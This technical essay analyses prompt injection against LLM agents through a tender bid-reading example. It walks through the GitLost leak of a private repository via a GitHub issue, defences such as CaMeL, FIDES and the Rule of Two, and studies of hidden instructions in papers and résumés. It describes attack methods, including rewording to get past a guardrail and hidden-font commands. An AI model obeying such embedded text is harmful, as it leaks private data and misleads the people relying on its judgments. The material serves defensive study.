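Holding the writes back, instead of checking each one as the agent makes it, lets the host count everything the run produced. The model also gets no feedback on which text the later filters refused, so it can't reword that text and try again in the same run.

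The second model is the weakest of these checks. It is the same type of model as the agent and has to read whatever the attacker got the agent to write, so text that misled the agent may also mislead the second model. Because its output is restricted and it has no write permission, the worst it can do is give the wrong verdict.

GitHub's specification also requires output types for an agent that has nothing to post, lacks a tool, lacks data or could not finish. Similar outputs would be good for the bid-reading agent, because a model that must choose among "strong", "possible" and "unsuitable" can't report that a bid refers to a certificate it can't look up. Adding a fourth label, "needs a person", would raise the capacity of the labels from 63 to 80 bits, which matters little if suppliers never see the labels. A hostile supplier could write a bid that tries to get this label applied to rival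 bids and delay them, although the buyer would at least look at those bids.

The specification acknowledges that, despite these controls, an agent may still write something inappropriate that looks legitimate and stays within every limit. GitHub's threat model also excludes covert channels, such as data encoded in the choice of words. This exclusion is reasonable for a product whose agents may post free text in public, since an attacker who can get a file into a comment doesn't need to encode it.

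### The GitLost disclosure

On 6 July 2026, Noma Security published *GitLost: How We Tricked GitHub's AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*. Its demonstration used a workflow in a public repository that started when somebody assigned an issue to a person. Claude Opus 4.6 then read the issue and could post a comment on it. MCP Directory's *GitLost* reproduces the workflow's settings, which requested only read permissions and allowed no writes other than that comment.

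The issue was disguised as a sales executive's note after a meeting and listed three requests: a new colour on the login page, the contents of the public repository's README (the file that introduces a project), and the contents of the README in a private repository, `testlocal`. The agent answered all three in a public comment. The private file held only a title and the words "Developer test local", but the agent could have posted other files from that repository in the same way.

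InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) calls the instructions concealed, although they were in plain view as a numbered question. InfoQ quotes a reader on the forum Hacker News who points out that in a system like this the user's text "is intended as instruction". The workflow existed to answer issues, so the failure was that the agent answered someone who had no right to the information. A filter that looks for suspicious commands would have trouble with such a request, because an employee could have asked the same question for a good reason.

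Much of the coverage focused on the word "Additionally". Noma reports that GitHub's guardrails had stopped the attack and that adding this word led the model to reframe its answer instead of refusing. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* describes researchers trying variations until one worked. This is weak evidence that the word mattered, because models give different answers to the same prompt, and one success after several attempts doesn't show that an earlier wording would have failed again. The accounts also disagree about which guardrail failed. MCP Directory attributes the failure to the second model, which checks the output, while The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* describes the agent itself answering where it should have refused.

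Noma's claim that an attacker needed only to open an issue "and wait" also deserves some caution because, according to MCP Directory, the researchers assigned the issue themselves in the demonstration. A real attacker would have depended on a project member or an automatic rule to do it. A February 2026 version of GitHub's security guide also describes a lockdown that switches on automatically when a workflow in a public repository uses a custom token. The lockdown keeps the token away from private repositories and shows the agent only text by people with permission to change the project's code. If it worked as described, it should have stopped the leak. None of the published accounts explains why it didn't, so it is hard to tell how many ordinary workflows a stranger could have attacked this way.

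### Which limit was too loose

Most of GitHub's limits held during the attack, and the private file still ended up in public:

| Limit | In the GitLost demonstration |
|---|---|
| Read-only agent | The agent changed nothing in either repository |
| Credentials kept out of the container | The agent never had the token, but the gateway used it on the agent's behalf |
| Firewall | The data left through GitHub's own comment tool |
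| Permitted kinds of write | The agent posted a comment, which the owner had allowed |
| Removal of links and credentials | The README contained neither |
| Check by a second model | It let the comment through |
| Repositories the token could read | They included a private one |

The last limit was too loose because the researchers had created a separate token with wider access, which included `testlocal`. The workflow's own settings covered only the repository it belonged to. GitHub states in its FAQ that an agent can read other repositories only if the owner sets up a personal access token for them. A token limited to the public repository would have made the third question unanswerable, whatever wording the attacker chose. The gateway was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, able to read a file that the issue's author could not.

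The comment tool was the second weak point. GitHub's configuration controlled which kind of write the agent could make, but no rule restricted where the agent could post text based on where the text came from. A check for credentials would miss a private file that contains none. A rule barring a run from posting publicly after it has read a private repository would have caught this case without examining the text.

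Several programmers argued that GitHub was not at fault. One wrote on the demonstration's page that the researchers had chosen to give an AI a token for private repositories, and another pointed out that GitHub tells owners in its documentation to grant access to as few repositories as possible. MCP Directory replies that any demonstration has to set up the conditions it tests, and that one token for a whole organisation is convenient enough that some real projects probably have one. Both points are fair. The demonstration shows what a broad token makes possible, but nobody has counted how many projects use one. Sasi Levi, who led the research at Noma, described the cause in *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos* as a mismatch between where an agent's permissions apply and where its input comes from.

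GitHub may share some responsibility because of its default settings. According to Aident AI's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection*, an owner can list the repositories an agent may read, but without that list the agent may read every repository its token can reach. Aident sells a product for connecting agents to services such as GitHub, and its guide describes the defaults after the disclosure. If the same default applied earlier, an owner who added a broad token and changed nothing else would have exposed every repository the token covered. Allowing access by default is the opposite of the fail-safe defaults that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

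GitHub released no code fix and did not answer questions from The Register, a technology news site. Noma had proposed a note in the documentation to warn owners about sharing keys between repositories, but The Next Web reported that GitHub had not added it. Callahan (2026), in *GitLost*, reports that GitHub did update its documentation to describe the vulnerable set-up, but does not quote the new text. In June, before the disclosure, GitHub had announced that workflows could run on the token built into its automation service, so fewer owners now have to store a personal token (*Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token*, 2026).

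An owner can prevent or limit this kind of leak in several ways. Limiting the agent to the current repository removes its access to the private data. Requiring a person to approve each public comment would probably have caught the README, though a tired reviewer might have approved it because the exchange looked friendly. Restricting the agent to a fixed set of outputs would have greatly slowed the leak. If the workflow could only attach one of eight labels to each issue, each label would carry 3 bits. The text of the private README has 32 characters, or 256 bits at one byte each, so an attacker would have needed 86 issues to extract it.

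An agent that can only output labels can sort bug reports but cannot answer questions. Some projects want an agent to consult private code before it replies to the public, which a token with narrower access would prevent. Aident recommends splitting this work into two stages, so that the agent that reads a stranger's issue cannot access the private repositories.

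## Separating documents from each other and from agents that can act

The limits described so far leave all 40 bids in one prompt, so a paragraph in bid 10 can change how the model judges bid 11. The agent's answer may also carry an injection to a second agent that can act, such as the one that writes letters.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose six designs for these problems, all based on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current models, so each design gives up some flexibility.

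### One model for each document

The map-reduce design takes its name from a method of splitting a large computation across many machines. Each document gets its own model, and a final step combines the results. For the bids, the host could work like this:

```
# The map step gives each bid to a fresh model with no tools and no other bid in its prompt.
for each bid_id in snapshot:
    reply = ask_model(INSTRUCTIONS, snapshot[bid_id])
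    if reply is one permitted label, one price and one delivery time:
        results[bid_id] = reply
    else:
        results[bid_id] = "needs a person"
```

# Reduce: ordinary code, with no model
sort results by label, then by price
```

Suppose bid 10 contains an instruction to rank it first and mark down its rivals. The model reading bid 10 can give it the best label, but its reply has no field for any other bid. It also can't leak a rival's price, because its input doesn't include any. If the injection produces a malformed reply, only bid 10 goes to a person, whereas in the original design one bad label could block the whole answer. The hostile bid can't use up the reading budget, because the host delivers each page exactly once.

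This version also uses fewer input tokens. Each call includes about 2,000 tokens of instructions and a page of up to 2,000 tokens, so 40 calls use about 160,000 input tokens instead of 1.9 million.

The hostile bid still controls its own label, price and delivery time, and the reduce step can let these affect other bids. For example, the buyer's code might reject any bid that costs over 10% more than the cheapest. If the injection gets bid 10's price recorded as $1, the code rejects all 39 rivals. Comparing each price with the median is safer, because one false price can move the median only as far as a neighbouring price. Even then, an undeserved "strong" label can displace a rival if the buyer invites only three suppliers.

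A model can carry out the reduce step if the host first restricts what the map step returns, for instance to a number. Free text would undo the separation. If each of the 40 models wrote a short comment and a last model summarized the comments, the model reading bid 10 could copy the bid's instruction into its comment, and the instruction could again influence how the last model treats every rival bid.

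### Résumés and product reviews

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the same design to a résumé screener. If one model reads all the résumés together, one of them can contain an instruction to ignore everyone who worked for a certain company. In their design, a separate model reads each résumé, the host collects only a fixed set of facts, such as years of experience and highest degree, and ordinary code ranks the candidates.

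A recruiter may also want a written explanation. A model that has seen only the recruiter's request and the job advertisement writes a template, such as "candidate X is the best because they have Y more years of experience than the others". It also writes a small program to calculate Y from the candidates' years of experience. Separate models read the résumés and supply those numbers. A hostile résumé can't change the template, but it can make the model that reads it report 20 years of experience instead of two, which makes the honest candidates look worse by comparison. Showing the recruiter the résumé line that each number came from would help catch this.

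A separate model marks each product review against fixed categories such as "good price" or "easy to use", and code adds up the marks. If a toaster has 50 reviews, one hostile review can change the share that call it easy to use by two percentage points. Its author could have done the same by writing an ordinary favourable review. This limit applies to each review, though, so someone who posts 30 fake reviews is counted 30 times.

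The categories also limit what a shopper can learn, because a list written in advance may have no place for an unexpected fault, such as a toaster that catches fire. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an alternative in which one model reads all the reviews and quotes a passage to support each point. A shopper can then check why the model praised one product, but may not notice that a hostile review made it leave out another.

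### What separate readers miss

A model that reads only one bid can't tell whether $80,000 is a good price, and 40 models that each read one bid may use the word "strong" inconsistently. Code can compare prices and dates once the models have extracted them, but it can't easily weigh two different approaches to the same job.

References between documents also cause problems when a model reads each document separately. A bid may refer to an attached price table, or its certificate may have expired before the date given in the bid. The host can reduce this problem by grouping files by author, since a supplier gains little by attacking its own documents. One model can then read everything a supplier sent and check it for contradictions.

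Some problems appear only when bids from different suppliers are compared. Two bids might name the same engineer as a full-time project manager, or share whole paragraphs because the bidders colluded. Code can find the repeated name if the operator thought to extract names. A model that read both bids together might notice the repetition without being asked to look for it.

As a compromise, the host can compare bids in pairs, asking a fresh model to choose the better bid in each. With 40 bids, there are 780 pairs. The hostile bid could win all 39 of its own comparisons, but it would take at most one win from each rival and could not affect comparisons between two honest bids. At about 6,000 tokens per pair, this would take 4.7 million input tokens, more than twice as many as the original agent. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the losses for each of their designs but do not measure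 them, so it is hard to say how much accuracy a buyer would lose.

### Committing to a plan before reading

The remaining designs deal with agents that act on what they read. In the plan-then-execute design, the model chooses its tool calls from the user's request before it sees any untrusted data. If a user asks the agent to send today's schedule to their boss, the plan is to read today's calendar and then email the result to the boss's address. Because the plan is already fixed, a hostile calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can still change all of the email's text.

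A fixed plan protects less when it leaves important arguments open. Suppose an agent that tidies a user's computer commits to two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. An injection could still make it find confidential files and move them to a public network drive.

The design does not stop documents from influencing each other. The bid-reading agent in effect already has a fixed plan to read 40 pages and answer, but the hostile bid can still lower its rivals' labels.

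### Keeping documents away from the planner

The dual-model design, which Willison proposed in 2023, divides the agent in two. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads a document. A quarantined model reads documents but has no tools, and ordinary code passes data between them. For example, the agent could email a supplier in four steps:

1. The privileged model asks the quarantined model to find the contact address in bid 10.
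2. The code stores the answer as `$VAR1` and tells the privileged model only that `$VAR1` exists.
3. The privileged model requests an email to `$VAR1`.
4. The code replaces `$VAR1` with the stored address and sends the email.

An instruction in bid 10 never reaches the privileged model, which chooses the tools. But the instruction can still make the quarantined model return a false address, and the privileged model can't detect this because it never receives the address.

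Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues developed this idea into a system called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL's privileged model writes a whole program before the agent reads any untrusted data. If the buyer asked it to invite the best suppliers, the program might look like this:

```
for bid_id in bids:
    page  = read_page(bid_id)
    label = quarantined_model("strong, possible or unsuitable?", page)
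    if label == "strong":
        send_email(to=registered_contact(bid_id), body=INVITATION)
```

CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter, which records where each value came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, it checks these records against the operator's policies. A policy might forbid emailing private data to anyone without permission to read it. The policies matter because the program fixes only which actions are possible, not the values passed to them. If the address came from the bid instead of the firm's own contact list, a policy that checks the address's source could stop the email.

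*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the fixed program's guarantee control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can influence which of the program's existing paths the agent takes, but it can't add a new one. In the example, the hostile bid can get the label "strong" and receive an invitation, but it can't make the agent email rival bidders' prices to anyone.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this weakness branch steering and examines it in agents that operate a computer through its screen. Such an agent's plan needs many branches because nobody knows in advance what a page will show, and a fake button can send the agent down the wrong one. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) tested such attacks on 101 tasks. The attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against a standard agent and 89.5%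 against a basic dual-model one. Their defense, which fixes in advance the values and destinations each branch may use, lowered the attack success rate to zero and kept utility on harmless tasks at 97%, although they designed both the defense and the benchmark. Using the firm's contact list limits the bids program in a similar way, but the undeserved invitation would still go out.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL and nine other defences on AgentDojo tasks, using an attacker that rewrote its injections after seeing which ones worked. The paper rated CaMeL the most effective overall, but on four of the five models CaMeL also caused the largest drop in harmless tasks completed. Ma and colleagues developed one of the competing defences, so they had some interest in the result. CaMeL is also slow. Li and colleagues, who compared it with ToolFence, attribute this to the programs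 it writes, which are longer than ordinary tool requests.

### Labelling data with FIDES

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, lets the planner choose its next step during the run instead of writing the whole program first. It labels every piece of data with whether it is trusted and who may read it (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*).

When the agent combines data, FIDES combines the labels. Anything that includes untrusted data becomes untrusted, and only people allowed to read every part may read the result. For example, the buyer and supplier A may read bid A, and the buyer and supplier B may read bid B. Only the buyer may read a summary of both, so the host would refuse to email it to either supplier.

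Before running a tool call that could do harm, the host can check that no untrusted data influenced the planner's decision to make the call. If the call sends data, the host can also check that every recipient is allowed to read that data.

With these rules alone, an agent would lose most of its tools as soon as it read one untrusted page. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted results in variables, as the dual-model design does, while the planner can still read trusted ones. If the planner needs information from a hidden email, it can ask a quarantined model a question and restrict the answer to yes or no. An operator may decide that one bit from an untrusted source is safe enough for the planner to read, since it is too short to contain an instruction.

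Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, but left out the restricted answers because few of the tasks needed them. The table compares an ordinary agent, the same agent with labels and policy checks, and FIDES with and without the checks. The last four columns give the share of tasks solved when there was no attack.

| Agent | Successful injections | Office | Travel | Bank | Slack |
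|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with policy checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, without policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding data in variables stopped only some attacks, because the planner could open a variable and read the injection. The policy checks stopped the rest. The ordinary agent solved 82% of tasks, while FIDES with checks solved 52%, weighted by the number of tasks in each setting. Using a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, reduced this loss, raising the share of travel tasks FIDES solved from 41% to 68%.

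Many of the failures were intended, because several bank tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the checks forbid when the file is untrusted. Ma and colleagues found that tasks of this kind are also the most dangerous without a defence. Fixed attacks on an undefended GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to a document, compared with 63.9% or less when the request was more precise.

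The zeros in the table need some caution. Costa and colleagues decided which data was untrusted by looking at which fields AgentDojo's attacks use, and a real operator wouldn't have that information. With policy checks on, AgentDojo counted three successful attacks against FIDES. Costa and colleagues reviewed the successful attacks by hand and excluded those that the checks had blocked, those whose actions the policies allowed, and those that only changed some text without altering the agent's actions or leaking data. The last exclusion makes sense for a system meant to control actions, but changed text is the main danger for an agent that reads bids. Costa and colleagues note that an email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary, which the agent would then send.

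### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL and FIDES assume that the user's request is trustworthy. This assumption can fail when the "user" is another agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, one sent messages, and an orchestrator gave the other two their tasks. The researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address, then asked the system to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague called Julie on Slack.

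The injection did not change the first two programs, because neither the database agent's planner nor the orchestrator's saw the data. The orchestrator then inserted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planner treated the entire request as coming from its user and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. The same could happen to the buyer if the bid-reading agent's summary became part of the letter-writing agent's instructions.

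The multi-CaMeL extension splits each request between agents into two parts. The first is an instruction, which may not contain anything derived from a tool's output. The second is data held in variables, which the receiving agent's program can use but its planner can't read. The orchestrator would then write "send the provided content to the recipient" and pass the summary separately.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, using five models and 949 attack cases per model. Without CaMeL, 12.9% of attacks succeeded on average. When each agent used CaMeL separately, 0.2% succeeded, all through boundary laundering, and with multi-CaMeL none succeeded. Most of the successful attacks without CaMeL were against two older models, GPT-4.1, which followed 36.1% of the injections, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which followed 24.6%. GPT-5.5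 followed none, but the researchers warn that attacks adapted to it might still succeed. Shumailov, one of CaMeL's designers, also worked on this study.

All of these runs used CaMeL without data policies, so they measured only the protection that comes from fixing the program in advance. Garby, Gordon and Sands had found that the interpreter used in these runs can label a value as trusted even when it depends on an untrusted condition. For example, a program might set `reject` to "no" and change it to "yes" only if a bid lacks a certificate. If the bid claims to have one, `reject` keeps its original value and its trusted label, even though the supplier's claim decided the outcome.

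The drop in performance was clearest on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks for several agents. Using CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average. Most failures happened because the program had no step for something the agent learned only during the run. In others, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, which the program treated as the data requested. A buyer would have the same problem if a bid quoted a price for 500 units when the tender asked for 1,000 and the program didn't check the quantity.

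### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler rule that an operator can apply without a special interpreter or labels. Until models can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrusted input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

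The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta but covers more than data theft, because C includes actions such as deleting a record. Meta's example is an email assistant that has all three properties. The operator could remove A by letting the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, or B by running it in a test environment with no real data. To remove C, the operator could let it write only to trusted recipients or have a person approve each message.

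An agent can also change its combination during a session. It might start by browsing the web without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal files. Any injection it picked up on the web is still in its prompt, but can no longer make the agent send the files out.

The security company Evoke Security (2025) calls the rule a good starting point but not enough, because human approval shifts the burden to users, who often fail at it. Meta acknowledges that a user may blindly confirm a warning. An agent with A and C can also do harm without private data, since a prompt injection could make it post spam or submit false forms. Meta lists spam among the dangers that the rule doesn't address.

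The bid-reading agent satisfies the rule because it has A and B but not C. Meta says the rule doesn't prevent misinformation in an agent's answer, which it classes as a less serious outcome of prompt injection, but in a tender such misinformation can decide who gets the contract.

An operator who checks each agent separately can also miss a dangerous combination. The letter-writing agent has the firm's contact list and an email tool, which gives it B and C. Once it reads the other agent's free-text summary, it is processing text a supplier may have influenced, so it has all three. If it receives only bid numbers and labels that the host has checked, the supplier has no way to write an instruction to it.

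## Documents that manipulate the analysis itself

Suppose every limit in the bids example holds. The agent reads each bid once, finishes on time, contacts no outside server and returns 40 valid labels with a short summary. But it labels bid 10 "strong" when it should have labelled it "unsuitable". The buyer invites that supplier to negotiate, and nothing in the host's log looks unusual.

Say the tender requires delivery within 30 days and this supplier needs 60. It could get the wrong label in any of these ways:

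- **Embedded command:** the bid admits to 60 days, but a paragraph tells the model which label to give.
- **Imitated criteria:** the bid admits to 60 days, but a paragraph laid out like the buyer's own scoring notes explains that delivery time doesn't count in this tender.
- **False claim:** the bid promises delivery in 30 days.

The command and the imitated criteria are prompt injection, because they make the model depart from what the buyer asked it to do. The false claim is not prompt injection, because the model correctly applies the buyer's standard to a lie. A person reading the same bid would probably make the same mistake.

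Self-praise is harder to classify. People expect a supplier to call itself excellent, and they discount the claim. The same praise written in a bid as if by an independent assessor comes closer to imitating the buyer's evaluation.

*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) classifies whether text is hidden separately from what the text tries to achieve. For example, a supplier can print a command in plain view or hide an ordinary list of products in white letters.

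### Why permissions cannot catch it

The host can refuse a request for the firm's contracts because no legitimate run needs them. It can't refuse the label "strong" for bid 10, because labelling bids is the agent's task and "strong" would be the right label if the supplier could deliver on time. FIDES stops untrusted data from influencing a payment, but the host can't stop bid 10 from influencing its own label in the same way, because a label that ignored the bid would be useless.

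Chang and colleagues call this type of attack content-only manipulation. In their example, a user asks for a summary of an invoice for $500, and injected text makes the agent report $50. The agent takes the same actions as it would without the injected text, so checking the names and order of its tool calls can't show that the answer is correct.

Tests of permission systems show the same gap. *CapLite* (2026) fixes every write before the agent reads any untrusted text. An audit of 25,452 test episodes found no violation of its rules, but injected text could still change the final answer. *AgentCap* (2026) checks tool calls as they happen, but 5.09% of AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o still succeeded. One of the three remaining kinds of attack aimed only at a text response.

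*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports 69 successful attacks in 4,745 AgentDojo runs under a policy that tracks where data may flow. In 23 of them, the agent only attempted a call, which the benchmark counted as a success. In the other 46, the agent recommended the attacker's business in its answer. These 46 are about 1% of runs, but they all came from a single attacker goal, so the overall rate is a poor guide to how often attacks would succeed against an agent that only produces answers. The false pressure report in Aljumaily and colleagues' tests was similar because the agent had permission to write the report.

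*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) proposes auditing an agent's output before anyone sees it, because CaMeL controls what goes into tools but doesn't inspect the answer. Such an audit could find an injected instruction that the agent has copied into a summary, but a wrong label contains no instruction for the audit to find.

### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

The most detailed evidence comes from academic peer review. In mid-2025, readers found preprints containing hidden instructions for language models to give a positive review. Researchers have since tested how well this works, using papers that human reviewers had already scored.

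The largest recent test, *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), had 12 models review 898 papers from the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICLR. Each model reviewed every paper twice, once unaltered and once with a hidden instruction at the start. The researchers hid the instruction by altering a font so that a person saw an ordinary copyright notice while software extracted a demand for praise. For each model, they counted how many of the papers it had rated below 8 out of 10 when unaltered reached 8 with the instruction. The table gives the results for five of the models.

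| Model | NeurIPS 2022 | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.1% | 91.9% | 25.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 65.4% | 69.4% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.2% | 47.4% | 25.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 4.9% | 0.4% |

Newer models did not always resist better. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, released in May 2026, was the newest model in the test, and the instruction raised the scores of between 63% and 71% of its low-rated papers to 8 or more. The low rates for GPT-5.4 apply only to one blunt instruction in one position. On Gemini-3-Flash, moving the instruction to the end of the paper raised the success rate to 87%, and changing the wording had an even larger effect. The researchers didn't try to find a wording that worked on GPT-5.4.

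Li and colleagues also report that reviews became less critical, even from models that kept their scores low. For example, 39% of Claude Haiku 4.5's reviews contained fewer negative remarks after the injection. This is weaker evidence because the comparison did not include repeat reviews of unaltered papers, which might also contain fewer negative remarks by chance.

Other tests found much smaller effects, often because the models already rated the papers highly. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested two papers with a hidden prompt like those found in the preprints. Without the prompt, the model gave them average ratings of 8.3 and 8, which left little room for an increase. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) measured an average increase of about 0.35 points, to 7.21, across 1,441 papers. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, got acceptance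 rates of up to 100% with simple injections, but many of the models accepted more than 95% of papers without them. A small effect can therefore mean that the reviewer is too lenient to be useful, rather than that it resists manipulation.

*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) reports an informal test in which hidden prompts had no effect when the user explicitly asked for critical comments. This suggests that asking the bid-reading agent for each bid's faults, as well as a label, may make hidden prompts less effective.

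A dishonest author can also manipulate a model's review without including any instructions to it. *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?* (2025) describes an experiment that added exaggerated claims, unsupported by data, to the main sections of an article. A model scored both versions five times and gave the exaggerated one higher scores. *BadScientist* (2025) used an AI agent to write fabricated papers, which model reviewers accepted at high rates. The reviewers often identified a problem with a paper's integrity but recommended it anyway. Models used to detect the fabricated papers did barely better than chance, and adding explicit integrity checks sometimes raised the acceptance rate.

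### Instructions that organisers planted

Conference organisers have also used hidden instructions, to catch reviewers who submit machine-written reviews. The organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) describe their method in a blog post, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026). For each paper, they drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF to use both in the review. The list allows about 14 billion pairs, so an honest reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both assigned phrases by chance. They put the chance of even one false accusation in the whole conference at 0.0001, and a person checked every flagged review.

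The conference found 795 such reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. Of these reviewers, 398 were reviewing in connection with their own submissions, so the conference rejected 497 papers.

In each of the 795 real-world cases, hidden text changed what a model wrote and a person submitted the result. The true number was probably higher, because the method misses reviewers who reworded the text or noticed the instruction. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. However, the instruction only asked for two harmless phrases. A model that complies might still refuse to change its verdict, so these rates can't be compared directly with those in the table.

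In 2026, NeurIPS similarly hid prompts in papers to catch AI peer reviews, and unintentionally cast suspicion on one paper's authors. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer describes converting papers from PDF to Word, which made some of the prompts visible. He assumed the first paper's authors had planted them and initially rejected it. He withdrew the rejection after finding hidden prompts in a second paper and reading an online discussion. Hidden text therefore doesn't prove that a document's author is dishonest.

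### Résumé screening

Job applications are more like bids, because the candidates compete. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, had two models rank ten synthetic résumés for an IT support job. They compared a résumé's rank with and without one of two added sentences. The first described the candidate as exceptionally well qualified, and the second was an instruction to rank the candidate above everyone else regardless of the résumé.

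In one kind of pool, all ten candidates had five years of experience. In the other, half had ten years and half had five. The table shows how many places a candidate with five years of experience gained on average.

| Pool | Added sentence | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal candidates | Praise | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| Equal candidates | Command | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Mixed candidates | Praise | 3.0 | 0.0 |
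| Mixed candidates | Command | 6.5 | 2.6 |

An average candidate among ten equally qualified ones starts at rank 5.5 and can rise at most 4.5 places, so DeepSeek usually ranked the altered résumé at or near the top. Praise alone, without added qualifications or a command, was enough to do this. Praise mostly did not affect GPT-4o-mini's rankings, but the command often did.

Baxi and colleagues conclude that weaker candidates can occasionally outrank stronger ones. This seems to understate the command's effect on DeepSeek. If the model normally ranks the five experienced candidates first, the others start at rank 8 on average and could gain an average of two places by overtaking only each other. A gain of 6.5 places therefore means that the altered résumé usually passed most of the stronger candidates.

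The benefit shrank as more candidates added the sentence, and it disappeared when about 80% of the résumés in a pool of equally qualified candidates contained it. These effects may differ in size at a real employer, because both models are weaker than the best available in 2026 and the candidates differed in quality only by experience.

Real résumés are much closer to the point where injection benefits the applicant. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 résumés for hidden text and flagged 2,030, about 1%. The data came from hireEZ, a recruiting-software company that employs one of the researchers and uses their detectors. The researchers call 1% a lower bound, but they also estimate that about 14% of the detector's flags are false alarms. If that rate holds for the whole collection, the share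 of résumés correctly flagged is closer to 0.9%.

In more than 90% of the flagged résumés, the text hidden for software to read was professional content, such as lists of skills, with no commands. Applicants were already hiding such text in 2019 to get past keyword searches, before employers commonly used language models. In one of the two collections, the flagged share rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. These figures measure attempts, many of which may have had no effect.

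### Judges and scanners

A judge model, which scores another system's work, has the same weakness if an attacker can influence the text it scores. GitHub's second model was a judge model, and it let the private file through in the GitLost demonstration.

Code can also manipulate a model that scans it for security flaws or malware. Whoever wrote the code also wrote its comments, which are notes for human readers that don't affect what the program does. A comment can contain a command to report the code as safe, or a false statement that another team has already reviewed it. The operator can delete comments before the scan, but this also removes honest comments, which often help the model understand the code. Attackers can also put such text in variable names and in the messages a program displays.

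Unlike a bid reader, which can only read the document, a scanner can also run the program in isolation and record which files the program changes and which servers it contacts. Comments in the code cannot alter that record. This check is also incomplete, because the program may behave well during the test and badly later.

### Checks on the bid's label

The buyer can combine several checks on the agent's conclusion. The table shows whether each check would expose the undeserved label in each of the three versions of bid 10.

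| Check | Embedded command | Imitated criteria | False delivery date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the visible page with the extracted text | Only if the paragraph is hidden | Only if the paragraph is hidden | No |
| Match a quotation and apply the 30-day rule in code | Usually | Usually | No |
| Run again without the paragraph | Usually | Usually | No, because a true date would have the same effect |
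| Ask a second model | If that model resists the text | If that model resists the text | No |
| Have a person read the bid | Yes, if they notice the 60 days | Yes, if they know the real criteria | Only with outside information |

The embedded command and the imitated criteria are easier to expose because the bid still contains the true delivery time.

### Comparing the page with the extracted text

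The snapshot in the bids example is plain text, so a paragraph in white or tiny type looks the same as any other. A buyer who opens the original PDF doesn't see this hidden text. To detect it, the host has to keep the original file and compare its visible pages with the extracted text.

Zhang and colleagues built two detectors for hidden text. One uses fixed rules to find text that is smaller than 4 points, nearly the same colour as its background, or so faint that it barely marks the page. A model then judges whether each suspicious passage is an attempt at manipulation. The other detector gives a model the extracted text and images of the pages, and asks which of the text is missing from the images.

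They compared the detectors on 62,029 résumés and checked a sample by hand:

| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked | Contained deliberately hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Rules only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Page images only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

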